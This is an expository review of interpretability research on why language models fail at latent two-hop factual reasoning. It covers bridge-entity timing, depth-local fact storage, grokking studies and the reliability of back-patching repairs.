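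Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% on two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, so the flat result for the second hop is not a permanent limit either. Nobody has shown which of the two hops improved, because outside researchers can't inspect Gemini's hidden states.

### The same measurements on newer models

Later studies mostly confirm the order of the hops. In the small models that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch, shallower layers handled earlier hops and deeper layers handled later ones, although all the bridge entities were readable at the last token of the prompt. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model that formed the bridge by layer 5 and carried out the second hop in later layers. They trace its failures to upper layers that had never learned to look up certain facts from an internal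 bridge, so the second hop can fail even when the bridge forms in time.

For pretrained models, *Layer-Order Inversion* repeats the Patchscopes analysis on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions in more varied wording. On two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answers correctly, the bridge first appears at the last token of the source entity at layer 4.6, and the answer first appears at the end of the prompt at layer 10.1. In the older GPT-J, the layers are 4.4 and 8.4. This bridge-then-answer order fails only in longer chains. When the models know the single facts but fail to combine them, the paper attributes the failure to weak recall of the later entities and weak extraction by attention in the upper layers. In its account, the strength of recall and extraction matters more than their timing.

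*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest replication, which applies Biran and colleagues' questions and method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It divides the failures into two groups. In the first, the model can answer the same second hop when a different source entity leads to the same bridge. For example, it might fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but correctly name the spouse of the performer of another Lennon song. In the second group, the model fails with every source entity tested.

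| Model (layers) | Outcome | Bridge at t1 | Bridge at t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32) | Correct | 63%, 6.3 | 68%, 13.2 | 57%, 18.8 |
| | Fails from some sources | 75%, 6.0 | 60%, 9.8 | 23%, 20.7 |
| | Fails from every source | 49%, 8.2 | 18%, 21.1 | 18%, 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | Correct | 71%, 4.3 | 53%, 7.9 | 71%, 16.4 |
| | Fails from some sources | 74%, 4.7 | 64%, 9.5 | 39%, 17.4 |
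| | Fails from every source | 47%, 5.1 | 19%, 13.5 | 25%, 11.4 |

At t1, where the first hop ends, the delay is at most 1.9 layers in Llama and 0.8 in Qwen, and questions that fail only from some sources show almost none. The delay is larger at t2, the final position. When a model fails from every source, the bridge appears there an average of 8 layers late in Llama and nearly 6 in Qwen. But it is decodable at any layer there in fewer than one in five of these questions, so the average delay describes only a minority of the failures.

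Yao, Fang and colleagues conclude that these models often fail to move the bridge to t2. For questions that fail only from some sources, they suspect that the bridge arrives too weakly to set off the second lookup. When the models succeed, the answer depends on the bridge at t2. Replacing it with another entity (China instead of France in a question about a currency) changed the answer to match in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen. Their evidence supports a delay, but mainly in getting the bridge to the position where the model uses it.

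The layer numbers for Llama 3 8B also vary between studies. On questions the model answers correctly, the bridge first appears at layer 8.9 in Biran and colleagues' data, 6.3 in *CaKE*'s and 4.6 in *Layer-Order Inversion*'s. *CaKE* uses an instruction-tuned version of the model and *Layer-Order Inversion* uses different questions, but all three studies follow nearly the same procedure. The spread of more than four layers is larger than any difference between correct and incorrect answers at t1 in the original study, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

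Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, traced how much each position and layer contributes to the output of LLaMA 2 7B and found a different kind of lateness. They reversed the wording, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", so that the model processes "mother" before it reaches "spouse". On 568 questions about people, they compared the correct answer (Leopold) with two wrong ones. The correct answer scored highest 52% of the time, the bridge entity (Maria, Mozart's mother) 42%, and Mozart's own spouse 5%. In nearly nine failures out of ten, the model had completed the first hop and gave its result as the answer.

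In these failures, the later positions drew heavily on the word "mother" at about layer 28. That left only layers 28–31 to turn Maria into Leopold, although the parameters for such lookups are spread over layers 20–31. Those last layers raised Leopold's score, but the information from "mother" raised Maria's more. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou therefore say their results partly agree with the late-resolution diagnosis, and they saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The bridge may compete unusually strongly with the correct answer here because every entity is a person, whereas a country is a less plausible answer to a question about a country's currency.

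Layer 28 is much later than layer 8, where Biran and colleagues found information leaving t1 in the same model's failures. The studies use different wordings, and one measures the earliest detectable effect while the other measures the largest contributions. An early, incomplete transfer could precede a later, stronger one, but neither study tests for both.

### Is there a deadline?

All of these comparisons measure where the bridge appears. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, instead controlled the layer at which it appeared. Shi had the model read the bridge entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and recorded the name's hidden state at each layer. Shi then gave the model a two-hop question and inserted one of these states at the layer it came from, at the end of the phrase describing the bridge ("the country of citizenship of" some person).

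Inserting the state at layers 2–10 of Qwen2.5 7B, or 6–12 of Qwen3 8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so inserting the state at these layers achieved most of what was possible on these questions. Inserting it at late layers didn't help. The bridge therefore has to arrive by a deadline, as the late-resolution diagnosis requires. The model also keeps attending to the bridge long after that deadline. In Qwen2.5 7B, Shi could cut off attention to the bridge with little harm to the final answers only at layer 24 of 28 or later.

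It is less clear whether the bridge is resolved too late in ordinary failures. In the *CaKE* data for Qwen2.5 7B, the bridge is first decodable at t1 around layer 5 even when the model fails from every source, which is well inside the range where Shi's insertions worked. Averages can hide a group of very late cases, and the bridge may be decodable before it is in a form that the second hop can use. But in failures where researchers can find the bridge, it typically doesn't seem to appear late at t1.

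Shi also tested how often models succeed when given a clear, timely bridge. On 213 questions, three unmodified models combined their own facts 43–51% of the time. When Shi inserted the state of a different bridge entity at a suitable layer and asked for that entity's answer, the models succeeded 57–68% of the time. The comparison is loose because the bridge entities differ, but it suggests that a clear, timely bridge would prevent about a quarter to a third of the failures. The models knew 86–91% of the second facts when asked directly, so missing knowledge explains only some of the remaining failures. In many of the others, the second hop went wrong even though the bridge was clear and on time.

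## Why would later layers fail to use a fact the model has stored?

Each layer of a transformer has its own parameters, so a fact stored in one layer isn't automatically available to the others. Depth-local storage is the hypothesis that a fact stored in some layers cannot be looked up from other layers. If it is right, a model could identify the bridge entity early and still fail at the second hop, because the remaining layers don't store the second fact.

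Consider a model with eight layers that has learned "Lennon's spouse is Ono" as a single fact and stores it in layers 1–4.

| Layers | "The spouse of John Lennon is" | "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Look up Lennon's spouse | Look up the performer of "Imagine" |
| 5 | Ono is ready | Lennon is ready |
| 6–8 | Turn Ono into output | Need Lennon's spouse, but don't hold that fact |

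In the one-hop prompt, Lennon's name is in the input, so it passes through the layers that store the fact about his spouse. In the two-hop question, the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 5. The three remaining layers would be enough for another lookup, but the fact is stored in earlier layers. To answer, the model would need a second copy of the fact in layers 6–8.

Training on single facts does little to make the model store a second copy in its later layers. Training changes parameters to reduce errors in the output, and once layers 1–4 supply the right answer to the one-hop prompt, almost no error remains for layers 6–8 to correct. If the training text also included a question about the spouse of the person who wrote *In His Own Write*, a book by Lennon, storing the Lennon–Ono fact in the later layers would reduce an error, and the same copy would work for "Imagine". The hypothesis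 therefore predicts that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if its training included that fact as a second hop, though not necessarily in the same question.

### A second copy in the upper layers

The main evidence comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to random other entities, for 40,000 facts in all. The model saw every fact on its own, and it also saw two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. Wang and colleagues could then test it on new combinations of facts it had seen in other two-hop questions, and on out-of-distribution composition, which combines facts from the 5% it had seen only on their own.

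The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it answered at most 9.2% of the new combinations correctly. Accuracy on these kept rising and came close to 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Accuracy on out-of-distribution composition stayed at zero through 2 million steps. Larger models learned faster but showed the same pattern.

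Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to trace how the trained model reached its answers. Each question had three tokens: the source entity, the first relation and the second relation. By layer 5, the model had looked up the first fact and placed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. Later layers combined the bridge with the second relation and looked up the answer. When the slow improvement began, the bridge was already readable at layer 5 but had little influence on the answer. That influence grew as accuracy rose, so the second hop was the part that developed slowly.

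The delay makes sense if the model first memorises the two-hop answers. Memorising everything in this training set means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, about 314,000 items, whereas storing each single fact twice takes only 80,000. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which over time favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay and more two-hop questions per fact both shortened the delay. At 18 questions per fact, the model answered 96.7% of new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set.

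Wang and colleagues also found the bridge entity at layer 5, its usual place, on the out-of-distribution questions, so a late first hop didn't cause those failures.

They also trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for instance to say which of two people is younger. The model succeeded even with facts it had seen only individually during training. It looked up both ages in the lower layers, at separate positions, and compared them in higher layers. Both tasks require two stored facts, but in a comparison neither lookup depends on the other, so one copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough.

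Wang and colleagues inferred the second copy from the order of the computation and the pattern of failures, without locating it in the parameters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) looked for it by measuring how much storage the task uses. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer holds about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 fictional people, each with 21 facts, of which 17 named another person. Storing each fact once takes 21 entries per person, storing it twice takes 42, and memorising every two-hop answer takes 17 × 21 = 357.

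When the models answered two-hop questions directly, the amount they could learn at each size best fitted two stored copies of each fact. With a chain of thought, it fitted one copy, as expected if writing down the bridge entity lets the model use the same layers again. The measurement is rough. These models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and Johnston and colleagues don't regard the result as conclusive. Their trained classifiers also failed to recover the bridge entity from the hidden states. However, their tests on held-out questions supported two copies in every case.

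### The second fact needs practice in second place

Out-of-distribution composition changes both hops at once, so it can't show which one fails. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added tests in which only one of the two facts had appeared solely as a single fact. Zhang and colleagues repeated them in 2026 with the same numbers of entities, facts and training questions. After 3.5 million steps, their eight-layer model gave these results:

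| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in two-hop questions | Also in two-hop questions | 3,000 | about 100% |
| Only singly | Also in two-hop questions | 3,000 | over 80% |
| Also in two-hop questions | Only singly | 3,000 | almost 0% |
| Only singly | Only singly | 1,987 | almost 0% |

If the model has seen a fact only on its own in training, it can use that fact for the first hop but not the second. Depth-local storage, the idea that a fact is available only at the layers where it is stored, predicts this difference, because a fact learned on its own sits in the lower layers, where the first hop takes place, and is not available to the later layers that carry out the second.

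To test whether facts in two-hop training questions had some other advantage, such as more repetition, Ye and colleagues took some of these facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop. The facts remained in training as single facts and as first hops. The model then consistently failed new questions that needed them as second hops, while its other answers didn't get worse. Early in learning to combine facts, the model also did better on facts that had appeared more often as second hops.

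A model trained only on two-hop questions, without any single facts, still learned to answer new combinations, although it took longer. To use a fact in the second hop, the model must have been trained on questions where that fact comes second.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues varied the share of facts that appeared in two-hop questions. When the share was 80%, the model learned to use the remaining facts as the first hop, but at 50% or 30%, it never did.

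### Readable, but not yet usable

Even a practised second fact is not enough if the bridge entity reaches the upper layers in a form they can't use. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge from layer 5 with the logit lens in 92.1% of cases while the model was still memorising and answered hardly any new two-hop questions. These cases involved bridges reached through facts that also appeared in two-hop training questions. The figure later rose to 99.9%, but that change is too small to explain how the model went from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

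They then tested whether a readable bridge was also usable, by copying its hidden state from one question into another. In our example, this would mean inserting the state for Lennon from the "Imagine" question into a question about the birthplace of the performer of "Halo". If the upper layers can use the state, the model should answer "Liverpool", where Lennon was born. During memorisation this almost never worked. Once the model had learned to combine facts, it worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation.

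In between, the model came to represent each bridge entity more consistently. At first, the states for one entity pointed in different directions depending on the source that led to it. They became more alike as accuracy on new combinations rose. When a bridge was reached through facts the model had seen only on their own, its states came to resemble the others later, just as the model began to answer questions that started from those facts.

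Zhang and colleagues tested this consistency with an entity swap. In a two-hop training question, they replaced the bridge entity's layer-5 state with a state for the same entity recorded from a different single fact. This is like replacing the state for Lennon in "the performer of Imagine" with the one from "the author of In His Own Write" and checking whether the model still answers Ono. Swaps rarely worked early in training, but their success rate later rose along with accuracy on new questions. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring that position.

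These curves rise together, but that doesn't prove that consistent states cause the improvement. Ye and colleagues regard consistency as necessary but insufficient. In a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, the states became consistent early, but accuracy on new combinations took longer to rise because the upper layers still had to learn the second hop.

### What the upper layers learn from single facts

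Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why single facts don't teach the upper layers to find answers themselves. When the model reads "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers find Ono, so the upper layers only get practice in turning a representation of Ono into the output "Ono".

If so, the upper layers should be doing something simple on single facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting one matrix W to predict the final hidden state from the state at an earlier layer, both taken at the position of the relation:

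final state ≈ W × earlier state

From layer 5 onwards, the prediction was almost perfect for single facts, including those left out of the fitting. For two-hop questions, measured at the second relation, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved over the following layers. A fixed matrix can convert an answer from one format to another, but it can't fetch the bridge entity from another position, which the second hop requires.

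To find out what the upper layers depend on, which the linearity test doesn't show, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. On single facts, they stopped the relation's position from attending to the entity. This did serious damage in the lower layers but very little in layers 6–8. On two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation's position from attending to the bridge entity. This had hardly any effect in the lower layers, but accuracy fell to near zero when they blocked layers 6–8. The upper layers therefore depend on access to the bridge entity in two-hop questions, though they barely depend on access to the entity when the model recalls a single fact.

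Neither test shows directly that the facts are missing from the upper layers. Better evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who raised accuracy on the failed questions by teaching those facts to the upper layers. Making the upper and lower layers share parameters also raised it, both in their experiments and in those of Wang and colleagues.

Later layers may fail to use a fact because of how the bridge entity is represented when it reaches them, as well as where the fact is stored. In Zhang and colleagues' standard model, the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero (−0.003) with the layer-1 state of the same entity when the model read its name, so the two states are essentially unrelated in direction. Even if layers 6–8 held an exact copy of the facts about Lennon stored in layers 1–4, the Lennon state coming from layer 5 might not retrieve them. A usable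 second copy has to be in the right layers and linked to the form the bridge takes there.

### More hops need more layers and far more data

If every hop needs facts stored at its own depth, longer chains should require more layers. Yao and colleagues varied the number of layers in small models trained on an invented world of 250 entities and 10 relations. For each chain length, they used enough training data for a 12-layer model to succeed.

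| Hops | Training questions | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each additional hop requires roughly one more layer. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L that a transformer needs for k hops in the worst case:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

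Here p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the width of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the source entity doesn't affect where the model directs its attention. The bound confirms that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it is too weak to be useful at this scale. For the paper's standard model (d = 768, H = 12) at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only when a chain has more than a million hops. The accuracies in the table are much better evidence about chains of two to four hops.

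The amount of training data needed grew faster than the number of layers. In a larger world with 500 entities and 20 relations, the model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Three hops took 200,000 examples and four took 2 million. The main reason is that the number of combinations of relations rises from 20² = 400 for two hops to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples.

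The order of the training data also matters. Starting with two-hop questions and adding longer ones in stages reduced the number of four-hop examples needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. Data requirements still grew steeply when Yao and colleagues started from the pretrained GPT-2 or trained larger models, with up to 770 million parameters.

Yao and colleagues' models reached 100% accuracy on new questions, while Wang and colleagues' models scored zero on out-of-distribution composition. The results are compatible because the tests differ. Yao and colleagues arranged their entities in five tiers, with the facts about each tier pointing to the next, and started every question from the bottom tier, so a given fact always appeared at the same hop. In the larger world, the 20,000 two-hop training questions shared only 2,000 possible second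 facts, so each appeared about ten times on average. The test questions were new combinations of facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions, like those in the first row of Zhang and colleagues' results.

However, such practice isn't enough for longer chains. With 20,000 four-hop examples, each possible final fact also appeared about ten times on average, but accuracy was only 2%, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

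### How much of this applies to large pretrained models?

In pretrained models, the depth at which a fact is stored affects which hop the model can use it for. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024) describes experiments that fine-tuned OLMo 7B on new facts while changing only some of its layers. When the early layers learned a fact, the model could use it as a first hop but not as a second. When the late layers learned it, the reverse was true. The paper also finds that facts can be learned in both early and late layers, so a large model may have a copy in its upper layers that the small models lack.

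Other evidence suggests that recall isn't confined to one token position. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) combined a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, using the fine-tuned parameters only at chosen token positions. Using them at just the first entity and the final token recovered the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. These results locate recall by position, not by layer, but they show that the end of the prompt, where a model often has to carry out the second hop, can help recall a fact.

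The small-model results also help explain why Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues argued that storage order couldn't be the only cause, but their argument assumes that facts are scattered evenly over the layers. The small models look up all their single facts in the lower layers, and with that distribution the expected success rate is close to zero. None of the second facts in Balesni and colleagues' test questions had served as a second hop in training either, so depth-local storage predicts the failure they saw.

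Late resolution doesn't easily explain why Llama 3 8B still failed when Balesni and colleagues trained the second facts into layers above the first, although that training also weakened recall. They also suggest that the two facts may need different representations of the same entity. When a model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" separately, Hay is an output in the first fact and an input in the second, and the representation that suits one role may not suit the other. The near-zero similarity in Zhang and colleagues' model fits this suggestion. So does the partial success with second facts from pretraining, if pretraining text had already used those facts as second hops.

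Some failures in large models can't be due to the upper layers lacking a copy of the second fact. If that were the cause, a model should fail from every source that leads to the same bridge, but one group of the failures that Yao, Fang and colleagues studied occurs only from some sources. A bridge that arrives weakly or in an inconsistent form is a better explanation for these failures. Missing storage also can't explain failures on questions whose facts are all in the prompt, like those in *Physics of Language Models*.

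The small models could use a fact as a second hop only if they had been trained on it in that role, but this strict rule is also unproven for natural text. The invented worlds contain random facts in a single rigid format, and most of the experiments give each entity a single token. Real text states a fact in many ways and surrounds it with related facts, which may provide the needed training without explicit two-hop questions. Ye and colleagues offer their results only as preliminary guidance for large models, whose facts probably interact in more complicated ways.

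## What does back-patching recover, and what does that prove?

If a model identifies John Lennon too late, the earlier layers can't help it find his spouse, even if they store that fact. Back-patching gives the model another chance to use them. A researcher copies the hidden state from a layer where the model has already identified Lennon into an earlier layer, and the model continues from there. If late resolution caused the failure, the answer should now come out right. Biran and colleagues carry out the test in five steps:

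1. Run the model on the prompt and record the hidden state at one position after a source layer s.
2. Start a second run on the same prompt.
3. At an earlier target layer t, overwrite the state at the same position with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Generate the answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

Suppose a 32-layer model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" incorrectly, although the state at "Imagine" encodes Lennon from layer 12 onwards. A researcher could patch at t1, the end of "Imagine", by recording the state after layer 12 and inserting it after layer 4. The final position, "is", can then use the information about Lennon from layer 5 onwards, eight layers sooner than in the first run. The researcher could instead patch at t2, the final "is", by recording the state there after layer 20 and inserting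 it after layer 5. That state then goes through layers 6–20 a second time, and if one of those layers holds the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model may retrieve it on the second pass.

A patch lengthens the computation by s − t layers. In the t2 example, the copied state has already gone through 20 layers and has 27 to go, for a total of 47 in a 32-layer model. The model gains no parameters and needs no training. A back-patch repeats layers at just one position, while some other repairs repeat a whole block of layers at every position in the prompt.

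A patch changes nothing at earlier positions, so one at t2 leaves everything at "Imagine" as it was.

### How many failures a patch can recover

Biran and colleagues applied back-patching to the two-hop questions that each model got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own. They patched t1 and t2 in separate experiments, trying different source and target layers, and counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the correct answer.

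| Model (layers) | Failed questions | Recovered at t1 | Recovered at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |

The highest rate, 66%, came from one of the two Pythia models.

Patches at t2 recovered more questions than patches at t1 in all four LLaMA models, although in the largest the difference was only three questions out of 595. Biran and colleagues suggest that more of the failures may arise at the last position. This would fit the later evidence from *CaKE* that the bridge entity often doesn't reach t2.

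But the scoring also favours t2. The state at the last position leads directly to the output, so a patch there can change the answer whichever layers it connects. Many patches at t1 can't, because after the last layer where "is" attends to "Imagine", a change at "Imagine" has almost no effect on the next word. Even if equally many layer pairs were tried at both positions, fewer of those at t1 could have succeeded.

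Patching at t2 is also easier to apply to new questions because t2 is always the last token, whereas patching at t1 requires first working out where the first hop ends.

### Which layers the successful patches connect

For LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues mapped the source and target layers of the successful patches. At t1, patches worked best when they came from low source layers, near where the model identifies the bridge entity. Patches into high target layers never worked.

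Since the target must lie below the source, a patch from a low layer moves the state only a short way within the lower part of the model. Biran and colleagues say that such patches give the model a better chance of solving the first hop. Under the late-resolution diagnosis, we would expect them to help with the second hop instead. In this model, the bridge appears at t1 no later in failures than in successes, so these patches may work by improving a poorly formed bridge rather than by moving a late one.

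Back-patching from high source layers at t1 could fail because the representation of Lennon is by then in a form suited to output, as the Patchscopes results for this model suggest, and the lower layers can't use that form as input. If so, back-patching could fail on some questions even when late resolution caused the original error.

At t2, the results are closer to what the diagnosis predicts. Patches worked best from upper source layers to lower target layers. Biran and colleagues say that patching in this direction gives the model more time for the second hop, and access to facts that may exist only in its lower layers. The model would need that access if each fact were stored only at particular depths.

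However, a late state at t2 may already contain the answer, which could remain through the second pass and outrank the other candidates without a new lookup. Biran and colleagues could decode the answer there in 33% of this model's failures, and patches at t2 recovered 36%. The two rates are within eight percentage points of each other in all four LLaMA models. Similar rates don't mean that the same questions are involved, but counting the overlap would show how many recoveries might have happened this way.

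### An earlier patch between two prompts

In their Patchscopes paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already used patching to repair two-hop failures. For example, they split the question "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script" into a company description, "the company that created Visual Basic Script", which leads to Microsoft, and a CEO phrase, "The current CEO of". They ran the model on the company description, recorded the hidden state at its end, and inserted that state at the last word of the CEO phrase. Neither part could attend to the other, so this was equivalent to patching between two separate prompts.

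Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-hop questions but tested patching on only the 46 for which their model, Vicuna 13B, could recall both facts. In 33 of those 46, the first hop goes from a food to its country. The model answered 9 of the 46 correctly (19.57%) without patching and 23 (50%) with it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also report 35.71% for chain of thought, but the comparison is uneven. The model had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer, whereas the patching score counts a question as correct if any of the 1,600 combinations of source and target layers in this 40-layer model works. The chain-of-thought score must also come from a different number of questions, because no whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives 35.71%. They present patching as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to chain of thought.

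Unlike back-patching, the method requires the researcher to know where the question divides. It moves the state to a new position, where it replaces the name "Microsoft", while back-patching keeps the state at its own position in the full question. The two-prompt version also removes the rest of the question from the model's input, which might itself help.

It is a more direct test of the second hop, though. Most successes came from inserting the state at layers 6–16, and the source layer mattered less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later insertions fail because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and copied the result to the last position. This agrees with Shi's later finding that the bridge has to arrive by a deadline, but it doesn't show that the bridge arrived too late when the model first read the question.

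### One success in hundreds of attempts

Best-pair selection counts a question as recovered if any tested pair of layers gives the correct answer. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the target comes before the source, a model with 40 has 780, and a model with 80 has 3,160. With so many attempts, even a method that almost never works on a single pair can score high.

Suppose each of the 496 pairs had a 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, independently of all the others. Any single pair would then repair only one question in 500. But the share of questions that at least one pair repairs would be:

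1 − (1 − 0.002)⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 63%

That 63% is close to the highest rate Biran and colleagues found. But results from real pairs are correlated, because copying layer 20 into layer 8 does nearly the same thing as copying layer 21 there. If all the pairs succeeded on exactly the same questions, the score would be 0.2%. The calculation therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how many actual recoveries were luck. The number of pairs also can't be the only influence on the results, since LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than either 32-layer LLaMA model but the lowest recovery rates.

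It would also help to know the accuracy of back-patching with the same two layers for every question, and the recovery rate when the inserted state is random or comes from an unrelated question. Biran and colleagues don't report either measurement. The first can't be calculated from their maps, which show each layer pair's share of all successful patches rather than the proportion of questions it repairs.

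Biran and colleagues also applied back-patching to questions that the models had already answered correctly, and report 100% success at both positions. Best-pair selection almost guarantees this result, because only one of hundreds of layer pairs has to preserve the right answer. Copying a state back by a single layer usually changes little. At t1, one can copy the state from the last layer into the one before it, which affects only the information that "is" receives through attention in the last layer, when the model has normally settled on its answer. The result therefore doesn't show that back-patching is harmless, and anyone who wanted to use it would still need to know how many correct answers a fixed pair makes wrong.

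Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is "not a practical inference method", because only some of the patches give the correct answer. At present, only someone who already knows the answer can tell which ones do. The researchers think the method could become practical if someone found a way to choose the layers in advance, but they expect a chain of thought to work far better for anyone who just wants correct answers.

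Results from other tasks suggest that a fixed pair of layers would recover much less. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, back-patched a model that was misreading words in context, and no single pair matched the gain from choosing a pair for each question. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched image tokens using one pair of layers for each model and task, and accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

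### A controlled test with days of the week

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) tests back-patching with both fixed pairs and a control. Its one-hop questions shift a day of the week once, and its two-hop questions shift it twice. A one-hop question might begin "If today is Monday, then two days later it will be". The behavioural tests use SmolLM3-3B-Base, a 36-layer model that answers 96% of the one-hop questions correctly but only 36% of the two-hop ones. Guessing would score 14%.

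Serval copied the state at the last token from a later layer into an earlier one, as in Biran and colleagues' patches at t2. For the control, Serval inserted the state from a question with a different answer. Serval first tried 78 pairs of layers, using every third layer, on 210 questions, and then retested the two best pairs. The table gives accuracy with the question's own state, accuracy with the control state, and the difference in percentage points. For the third run, Serval reports only the differences.

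| Run | Questions | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 210 | 36.7%, 29.0% (+7.7) | 33.3%, 31.9% (+1.4) |
| Second | 420 | 38.8%, 36.0% (+2.8) | 40.0%, 31.2% (+8.8) |
| Third | The original 210 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third | 420 fresh questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

The best pair was 16 into 13 in the first run, 19 into 10 in the second, and 16 into 13 again in the third. Serval concludes that back-patching effects of this size aren't a reliable sign of where a model carries out the second hop.

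The results for 16 into 13 are somewhat better than this conclusion suggests. That pair beat the control all four times, and on the fresh questions in the third run the 95% confidence interval for its lead was 5.0 to 12.1 points. The other pair had the largest lead of all in the second run, but its lead in the third run was indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher who stopped after two runs could easily have picked the wrong pair.

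Even if the patch reliably beat the control, it may not have improved the model's answers. Patched accuracy was between 33% and 40%, and the model scored 36% on two-hop questions without a patch. Elsewhere, Serval reports unpatched scores of 32% for two-hop prompts without an opening context sentence and 9% for prompts with one. It is unclear from the back-patching appendix which baseline applies. If it is 32% or 36%, the patch helped by a few points at most, and part of its lead came from the control state lowering accuracy.

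The patching itself seems to work. When Serval took a state from a one-hop question whose answer was the required day and inserted it into the two-hop question from layer 28 onwards, accuracy rose to 94–96% on prompts without a context sentence. The model could produce the correct answer when a state supplied it, but its own late states rarely supplied it.

This is one small study of a 3-billion-parameter model. Counting forward through the week differs from recalling who married whom, and models may store the two kinds of fact differently. Serval also tested only the last position. We therefore can't infer how many of Biran and colleagues' recoveries would remain under a control, but the study does show how much the apparent benefit can shrink when the researcher must use the same layers for every question.

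### Three explanations for a recovered answer

Suppose a back-patch makes a model correctly answer "Yoko Ono" to a question it previously got wrong. Biran and colleagues attribute this kind of correction to the copied state gaining access to facts in lower layers. They see their results as strong support for the idea that the second hop needs later layers to have the same abilities as earlier ones.

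The extra layers could also help without supplying any new fact. The model might need more steps to strengthen a weak representation of Lennon, or to make an answer it had already computed more prominent. In that case, it wouldn't matter whether the repeated layers held the fact about his spouse.

The patch might also help simply by disturbing the computation. The model may have ranked Ono just behind a wrong answer, so almost any change to the hidden state could reverse their order. This is most likely when there are few plausible answers. If a patch replaced the model's answer with a random day of the week, it would be right one time in seven, and a search over 78 independent pairs would almost certainly find at least one correct answer.

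*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports how often an irrelevant state can appear to repair an error. The experiment took runs that had given a false answer and applied ordinary activation patching, which keeps each state at its original layer. A state from a correct run on the same prompt repaired 8 of 24 runs. A state from a correct run on a different prompt repaired 6 of 48, and a state from another wrong run on the same prompt repaired 3 of 24. Both kinds of irrelevant state succeeded one time in eight with a single attempt, and the paper treats this rate as its baseline. The samples are too small to be sure that the matching state did better than the state from a different prompt (p = 0.056). At some layers, a quarter of the patched runs produced neither the correct answer nor a false one, so a patch can remove a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

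Lepori and colleagues tried to rule out both disturbance and extra computation, though not on two-hop facts. They gave Gemma 2 9B a clue such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", surrounded it with unrelated sentences, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. They think the model sometimes fails because it uses the state at "bank" to process the question before it has worked out which kind of bank it is. This resembles late resolution, with a word's meaning in place of a bridge entity. Back-patching the state at "bank" raised accuracy on all three of their datasets.

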